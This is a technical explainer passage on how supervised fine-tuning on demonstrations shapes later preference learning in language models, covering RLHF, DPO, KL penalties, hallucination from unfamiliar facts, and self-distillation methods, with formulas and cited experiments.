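# Weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations as a basis for preference learning in language models

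## Demonstrations first, comparisons second: how the pipeline works

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering.

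Most developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant with two kinds of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers. The second is preference learning, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer that gets picked. Preference learning starts from the SFT model, usually draws its answers from that model, and usually penalizes departures from it, so faults in the demonstrations can persist in several ways. Experiments are needed to show how often they do, but much of the recent experimental work uses mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, rather than human preferences.

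### Imitation

Take the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" It comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models, and serves as the running example of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that happens to share its title with Lambert's book. For the first stage a labeler writes a good answer, perhaps "Yes, Cyril Ramaphosa, who took office in 2018." Training then raises the probability of each token of that answer by minimizing the loss

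$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over all the demonstrations. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer with its $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token $y_t$ at that point. The loss is the same one that produced the base model, except that it skips the tokens of the prompt, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. The outcome is the SFT model, written $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$.

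This formula doesn't measure whether one answer is better than another. If the labeler's knowledge is out of date and the demonstration names Jacob Zuma, the loss pushes the model toward "Zuma" exactly as hard as it would have pushed toward "Ramaphosa". In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this the behaviorist approach, in which the model reproduces behavior that people find desirable without anyone having to state what makes it desirable. The second stage is an attempt to recover that missing objective.

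### Comparison

Next, the SFT model randomly samples two answers to the prompt, and a labeler marks one as preferred ($y_w$, for "win") and the other as rejected ($y_l$, for "lose"). In the PRISM record, the two answers came from different models. One was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the human judge preferred it.

Most methods interpret such choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

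$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves these chances the same, so comparisons show which answer is better but not whether either is good.

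A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Developers fit it to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(d_\phi)\big]$$

where $d_\phi = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)$ is the gap between the two scores and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ means the average over the dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective has a brake in it:

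$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is normally the SFT model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the model's own answers. The penalty is needed because reward models are imperfect, and without it the language model tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons.

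The traditional algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It makes an answer more likely when the answer scores higher than a helper network, called the critic, predicted, and it limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, as *WildTrace* (2026) explains, and instead compares each sampled answer's score with the average score for a group of answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert and his coworkers coined in 2024, uses no human preferences and replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example against a known solution.

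Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes the other way, keeping the human comparisons and dispensing with both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution that lets one write the reward in terms of the language model itself. Substituting that into the reward-model loss gives

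$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

The reward model's score is replaced by $s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is now than under the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both answers in a pair score zero and the predicted probability that the preferred one wins is 50%. Training then widens the gap between the two scores, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. For the South African question, it widens the gap between the Ramaphosa answer and the Zuma answer using the stored pair, without sampling new answers.

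### Why demonstrations came first

The precedent for this order is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting its base model GPT-3 to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a method from earlier work on summarization and stylistic continuation to whatever customers typed into the company's interface. They hired about 40 contractors and went through three steps.

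1. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The count is a little generous, since the team built several training examples out of some instructions by varying the sample cases included in them. The demonstrations were also short: for prompts that contractors had written, the median answer was 18 tokens.
2. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between 4 and 9 model answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the pairs. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.
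3. The team ran PPO against the reward model on about 31,000 further customer prompts, with no human labels and with $\beta = 0.02$.

OpenAI started with demonstrations partly for a practical reason. It needed prompts that looked like instructions, but customers seldom sent those to plain GPT-3, which did not follow them, so contractors wrote the first prompts as well as the answers. SFT on that material produced the first InstructGPT model, which OpenAI released in beta in early 2021. People using that model and its successors then supplied most of the prompts for the later steps, so the demonstrations influenced even the prompts in the later data.

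A more general reason to start with demonstrations, which applies to systems built long after InstructGPT, is that comparisons are useful only if the answers differ in quality, and a base model may produce only unusable ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the example of a search agent. Before any SFT, its search queries were malformed, every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat. The algorithm could learn only once some attempts succeeded and others failed. This difficulty is called cold start. The agent's task was checkable, but a labeler choosing between two pieces of gibberish would have the same problem.

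The pipeline doesn't stop at demonstrations because good ones are expensive and, for qualities like tone or tact, there is no single correct answer to write down. Liu and colleagues give the usual argument that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The InstructGPT results fit this, since labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to an SFT model of the same size, 175 billion parameters, about 73% of the time.

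That win rate measures overall improvement but doesn't show which of the SFT model's faults survived. Ouyang and colleagues describe some that remained in the finished model. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered theories. The team suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises. The model also hedged on simple questions, and the team suspected that this came from the comparisons, because they had told labelers to reward humility. So not every flaw in a finished assistant comes from its demonstrations, and examining the assistant alone is not enough to tell where a flaw came from.

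The same project produced an early sign that imitating demonstrations well differs from answering well. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the usual test, loss on held-out demonstrations. Further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. The team trained for 16 passes and chose its final SFT models by reward-model score.

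### Where the SFT model comes back

The standard pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, uses the SFT model in four places after supervised fine-tuning ends.

Reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model and strengthens or weakens the answers that the model actually samples. If bad demonstrations have left the model producing "Zuma" practically every time, it will hardly ever sample "Ramaphosa" at first, so the reward will have few chances to strengthen that answer.

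The SFT model also supplies the answers that people compare. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons involved answers from SFT models, with a smaller share from models trained with PPO. Suppose both sampled answers wrongly name Zuma, but one is better phrased. The labeler picks that one, and the reward model learns to prefer its phrasing. Comparisons on other prompts may still teach the reward model to favor accurate names, but this pair does not help correct the error.

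The SFT model then serves as the reference. The KL penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved from it, so it penalizes moving away from a mistake as much as moving away from a good habit. How much this matters depends on $\beta$. Suppose the SFT model gives the right answer with probability one in a thousand and training raises that to one in two. The penalty on that answer is $\beta \log 500$, or about $6.2\beta$. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, the penalty is 0.12, which is small next to a score gap of 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ it would be 3.1, roughly enough to cancel the advantage of an answer that people prefer 95% of the time. With a weak penalty, the scarcity of good samples is probably the tighter constraint.

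The reference need not be the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the original GPT-3 as the reference and got similar results. However, they were testing whether a stronger penalty would restore lost benchmark performance, not whether faults from the demonstrations survived. DPO needs a reference too, and developers often apply it to public comparisons whose source model they don't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model to imitate the preferred answers, which amounts to SFT with those answers as demonstrations.

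Finally, the SFT model often provides the reward model's initial parameters, so the reward model may start with the same blind spots as the model it scores. There is little evidence that this matters. The InstructGPT team initialized its final reward model from a GPT-3 variant fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons, and found similar results when starting from the SFT model or plain GPT-3.

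These reuses don't guarantee that a fault will persist. Lambert advises practitioners that later stages can recover from some noise in the demonstrations, and that the design of the whole recipe matters more than perfecting each stage.

### The pipeline today

Recipes have grown longer since 2022, and the order is no longer fixed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe, starts with SFT, continues through six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF for open-ended quality that no program can check. It describes SFT as setting the floor for everything that follows. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference learning for work with checkable answers and go straight from SFT to RLVR. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, ran SFT after reinforcement learning for three of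 their six model sizes. Some systems have also learned to reason through reinforcement learning without any demonstrations.

A change that matters more for faults in demonstrations is who writes them. Contractors wrote InstructGPT's. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million examples, most of them synthetic, from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert reports that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. For K2-Horizon, two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated most of the tasks and solutions, and during one phase of SFT the developers trained on all of the solutions, including incorrect ones. With synthetic demonstrations, mistakes and gaps in knowledge come less from labelers and more from the teacher model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications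 in AI Governance* (2026) concludes that auditors checking demonstrations for bias need to shift their attention from the human annotators to the model that generated them.

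## Errors that imitation introduces

An SFT model copies some of its faults from the demonstrations. Others arise even when every demonstration is correct, because the model has to continue its own text instead of the demonstrator's, or because the demonstrator knew things the model doesn't. Better demonstrations help with the copied faults but not necessarily with the others.

### Copied mistakes

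The SFT loss is lowest when the model produces each answer as often as the demonstrators do. If one labeler in ten writes that Jacob Zuma is the president of South Africa and the other nine write Cyril Ramaphosa, a perfectly trained model outputs "Zuma" one time in ten. Scattered mistakes do limited damage, because a developer can always use the model's most probable answer, which is still "Ramaphosa". That doesn't work if most of the labelers make the same mistake, and more data of the same kind then only makes the model more consistently wrong.

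The loss also gives every token the same weight. In "Yes, Cyril Ramaphosa, who took office in 2018", the first comma counts as much as the first token of the name. So the model learns the length, tone and layout of the demonstrations along with their content, whether or not those are worth copying. For example, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical questions whose demonstrations left out the reasoning. The average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

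Another peculiarity shows up when one writes SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey. The direction in which SFT changes the model's parameters is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

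where $y^*$ is the demonstrated answer and $\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$ is 1 if the sampled answer matches it and 0 otherwise. The fraction takes the place of a reward. Only an exact match earns anything, and the reward is larger the less probable the model thought the answer was. If the model gave the demonstrated answer a probability of 1%, SFT pushes toward it 100 times as hard as reinforcement learning with a fixed reward of 1 would. Some demonstrations are improbable because they are wrong and the model knew better, and those get the extra push too.

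DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model gave to that token, which cancels the inverse-probability factor in the gradient. Token Cleaning estimates how much each token contributes to learning and drops the uninformative ones. Neither method can distinguish a surprising token that is a labeler's slip from one that is a correction the model needs, and DFT reduces the effect of both on training.

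The more common way to limit these errors is to choose demonstrations carefully. Jiang and colleagues cite a model that did well after fine-tuning on 1,000 varied, high-quality examples. But curators can remove only the mistakes they notice. Training on preference comparisons has to correct the rest, and experiments with deliberately unreliable demonstrations test whether it can.

### Compounding errors

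During SFT, the model learns to predict the next token of text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues text that it is writing itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes how an early mistake that the demonstrator would never make can put the model in a situation that its training didn't cover, and make it drift further and further from what it was trained on.

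Suppose a model gets 0.1% of tokens wrong and writes a 500-token answer. If the errors are independent, they accumulate but don't compound. The chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, and the average answer contains 0.5 errors. Errors compound when one makes the next more likely. In the worst case, every token after the first error is also wrong, and the average number of wrong tokens rises from 0.5 to about 107.

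Ross and Bagnell worked out the general form of this worst case in 2010, for what roboticists call behavior cloning, which is imitation by supervised learning. SFT is an instance of it. Suppose that a task has $H$ steps, each worth at most one point, and that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps along the demonstrator's own path. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \varepsilon H^2$$

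where $J$ is the expected total score, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, $\hat\pi$ is the learner, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The reasoning is that the learner has about $\varepsilon H$ chances to go wrong, and each can cost it up to $H$ points. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the possible loss. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a small example in which the loss really is that large.

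Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this makes imitation look worse than it is. The quadratic bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. They asked instead how well the learner does after $n$ demonstrations if it minimizes the logarithmic loss, as SFT does, and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that

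$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible total score and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, a stand-in for how complex the learning problem is. The length $H$ no longer appears. If a judge gives one score to the whole answer, a longer answer need not be any worse. If every step can earn a point, then $R = H$ and the shortfall in score grows in proportion to length, not to its square. Longer demonstrations contain more to learn from, and training with the logarithmic loss uses this extra information because it limits how far the learner departs from the demonstrator over the whole answer.

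The proof has conditions that may fail in practice. It requires one of the candidate models to match the demonstrator exactly, which is doubtful when a small model imitates a much larger one. It also requires the demonstrator to give the same answer every time, which human labelers don't do. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues found that error can again grow quadratically when every step earns a reward, unless mistakes are recoverable, meaning that a single wrong step reduces the total reward only slightly if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

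Their experiments mostly support the optimistic view. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. The same was largely true of text generation, though they call those results more nuanced. But Block, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that random noise in ordinary training barely changed the imitation loss but caused sharp swings in rewards over long tasks. So two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with nearly the same loss can behave quite differently on a long task.

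The quadratic bound is best read as a worst case rather than a prediction for language models. The better guarantee is also limited, because it compares the learner only with the demonstrator and can hold even when the demonstrator performs poorly.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

A model that faithfully imitates correct demonstrations can still learn to make things up. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, traces this to differences in knowledge between demonstrator and model. If a demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses the calculator provided, a model that imitates them will use it just as seldom, although it is worse at arithmetic, and will state its guesses with the demonstrator's confidence. If the model knows more than the demonstrator, it will look things up needlessly. Gao's main worry was that, in the first case, nothing in the output shows which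 statements are guesses.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same idea to chatbots in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarized. In his view, the base model contains facts, and fine-tuning teaches it how to use them. Suppose a demonstration asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer "Solo". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from the facts it has, while a model that lacks it learns to produce a plausible title anyway. The labeler can't tell which is happening. Schulman expected the problem to be worse for small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has so many facts that they lack.

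He recommended adding demonstrations that admit uncertainty, but thought that imitation could not teach a model when to admit it, so he proposed reinforcement learning for that. Gao had also noted that reinforcement learning rewards calibration, since overconfident models score worse, but warned that the usual KL penalty discourages improvements in calibration too.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers to each. If none was correct, they labeled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the resulting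 models on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its other answers had got worse. A simple formula fitted test accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

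$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the examples of each kind that the model has learned and $|D|$ is the size of the fine-tuning set. The damage was greatest when all the examples were unknown. Accuracy on facts that the base model had reliably known was still 95.6% at the early stopping point but only 55.8% after 50 passes. It also spread to types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

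Early stopping is thus one remedy, and removing the unknown examples is another. OpenAI made 16 passes over the InstructGPT demonstrations, more than Gekhman and colleagues would have made, but the data differ too much to tell whether this did harm. A third remedy is to keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". When half the training examples were unknown, a model trained this way answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right, while the ordinary model answered all of them and got 43% right. Over all the questions, this cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22%, but it also cut right answers from 43% to about 36%.

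#### Recent tests

Two experiments from 2026 confirm that demonstrations beyond the model's knowledge do harm, but they point to different mechanisms. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier test on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the main setup, accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the model was trained only on known facts.

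The researchers then tested whether the model was learning a habit of answering even when it didn't know, as Schulman had proposed, or whether the new facts were overwriting old ones. They taught it the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. The model knew none of these places, so a habit of guessing should have developed equally in both cases. Learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points with realistic names, but by at most 4 with codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities. Interference between similar facts explains these results much better than a habit of guessing does.

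However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument also covers questions that the model could never answer, and the argument has held up better for those. An earlier paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), reviews work suggesting that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar questions in its training data were answered.

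Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this with ordinary demonstrations instead of quiz questions. They took 3,468 crowd-written examples, split the answers into single claims, and questioned the Qwen3 4B base model about each one. By their criterion, about a fifth of the factual claims were unknown to the model. They then trained it on three versions of the data with different shares of known claims, and had each resulting model write biographies of 500 people.

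| Known share of factual claims in the demonstrations | Biographies refused | Correct share of claims in the rest | Correct claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three versions of the training data contained 302 refusals, but only the first produced a model that refused often. In that version, the demonstrations contained facts the model knew, with refusals where too little was left to say, so the refusals followed a pattern the model could learn. This supports Schulman's diagnosis, but it also suggests that imitation can teach a model roughly when to hold back, which he doubted. However, the cautious model gave far fewer correct facts in total. The number of claims per demonstration also varied somewhat between versions, and the test covered only one base model and one dataset.

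Becker and colleagues also examined whether later training repairs the problem, using the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. In the model's biographies, the share of correct claims was 30.7% after SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RLVR, while refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. On a broader set of topics, the share changed little, from 77.9% to 76.6% and then 78.5%. The later stages therefore partly repaired the problem, largely by making the model decline to write about unfamiliar people.

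### Imitating on the model's own samples

One way to limit demonstrations to information a model has already learned is to have the model generate them. A method called FLAME does this for factual questions, replacing the labelers' answers with the base model's. In tests by Becker and colleagues, models trained this way were no more accurate than models trained with ordinary SFT, because the base model's answers contained errors that training reinforced. Checking the answers against Wikipedia before training did help. A model's own samples are useful for training only if something corrects them, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

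#### On-policy distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the ordinary kind the teacher writes answers and the student imitates them, which is SFT on synthetic demonstrations. In on-policy distillation, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the student writes the answer and the teacher assesses it token by token. A common loss is

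$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t} \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. At each position in the student's own answer, the loss compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's and moves the student toward the teacher. If the student has made a mistake at token 40, the teacher's probabilities at token 41 show how to carry on from there. An ordinary demonstration would never have contained that situation.

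On-policy distillation targets compounding errors directly. It resembles DAgger, a robotics method in which the learner acts and an expert marks what it should have done at each step. It also gives more feedback than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which usually produces one score for a whole answer. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that Thinking Machines Lab used the method to bring a model to 70% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and matched reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have also reported using it. However, Fu, Huang and colleagues found the token-by-token version surprisingly brittle on long tasks, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about their paper.

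On-policy distillation doesn't stop the student from copying the teacher's mistakes, because it trains the student to match the teacher whether or not the teacher is right. It also doesn't remove the knowledge mismatch, since a teacher with more knowledge will still favor confident statements of facts the student hasn't learned. Most reported results are for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and they don't show whether the student ends up better calibrated about facts.

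#### Self-distillation from demonstrations

On-policy distillation needs a teacher whose token probabilities the developer can read, so human labelers can't serve as the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses the same model as teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees the demonstration and an instruction to write its own answer. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student therefore never imitates the demonstration's wording directly.

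The method works only if a demonstration makes the model a better teacher. On a task that required choosing the correct software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without the demonstration and 100% with it. The model given the demonstration also stayed closer to the original than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26, so the student had to change less.

SDFT beat SFT on all three skills tested and lost less of the model's earlier ability. After being taught about natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its training data ended, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly with SDFT and 80% with SFT. On questions that depended on the new facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. On the medical questions that had damaged Olmo-3-7B-Think, SDFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and kept most of the model's reasoning. Training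 on a fixed set of answers from the same hinted teacher gave better results than SFT but worse results than SDFT, so the student's own samples account for part of the gain.

SDFT therefore reduces compounding errors and avoids copying the surface features of demonstrations. It does not protect against false demonstrations, since a teacher with a wrong answer in its prompt will probably favor that answer, and Shenfeld and colleagues left noisy demonstrations to future work. One side effect closely matches Gao's argument. The student had no text, but it sometimes began its answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." because the teacher had one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss stopped this but did not remove the cause.

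SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computing as SFT and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the science task, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. The main experiments started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so they don't show that SDFT could replace the first stage of fine-tuning for a base model.

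SDPO, a related method described in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), gives the teacher feedback such as error messages instead of a correct answer, which would at least avoid depending on a demonstrator. Kaplan and colleagues use the name self-distillation for a different method. They trained on the demonstrations as usual but penalized the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself made after one pass over known facts. The penalty reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well as without it. This method addresses only the interference part of the knowledge mismatch and doesn't use the model's own samples.

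#### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned demonstrations into comparisons. Their method, SPIN, starts from an SFT model and has it answer the prompts in the SFT dataset again. Each demonstration becomes the preferred answer and the model's own attempt becomes the rejected one. Training then uses what is in effect the DPO loss, with the current model as the reference. The improved model writes new attempts for the next round, and becomes the new reference. In the ideal case, each round changes the model according to

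$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the model after round $k$ and $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. Answers that the model gives more often than the demonstrators become less likely, and answers that it gives too seldom become more likely. The process stops when the two distributions match, which is also where the SFT loss is lowest.

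SPIN's advantage is thus in its training process, which raises the probability of good text, as SFT does, but also lowers the probability of the errors that the model actually makes. Chen and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, using 50,000 of the prompts from that training. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with smaller gains each time. Further passes of ordinary SFT added less than a point. After one round of SPIN, the model roughly matched one trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, and after two rounds it scored higher.

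Training a model on its own attempts helps with compounding errors, though the feedback covers whole answers rather than single tokens. It may also discourage the model from making up facts where the demonstrations are cautious. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the original model made up exact percentages. In the demonstration, the assistant answered that it had no current data, and after one round of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) the model gave much the same answer. This is one example, and a demonstration full of facts that the model didn't know would encourage it to make things up.

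Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed demonstrations limit how well SPIN can perform. Bad demonstrations could make it do more harm than SFT, because it always treats the demonstration as the better answer. If a labeler wrote "Zuma" and the model answered "Ramaphosa", SPIN would reject the correct answer and train the model away from it.

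## How the reference model limits preference optimization

Suppose bad demonstrations have trained an SFT model to answer "Jacob Zuma" 999 times in 1,000 and "Cyril Ramaphosa" once. People prefer the Ramaphosa answer, but the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its reference. How far preference learning can move the model depends partly on the objective, which has an exact optimum, and partly on whether the better answer ever appears during training.

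### The best that the objective allows

For a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective asks for the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To solve it, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

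where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Training can't change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

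For two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Preference learning therefore multiplies the odds that it inherits from the reference model. If the rewards differ by 1, which means that people prefer the better answer 73% of the time, the multiplier is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. With only these two answers available, the better one ends up with the following probability:

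| Reference probability of the better answer | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.45 | 0.9996 | almost 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.96 | almost 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000007 | 0.02 | almost 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

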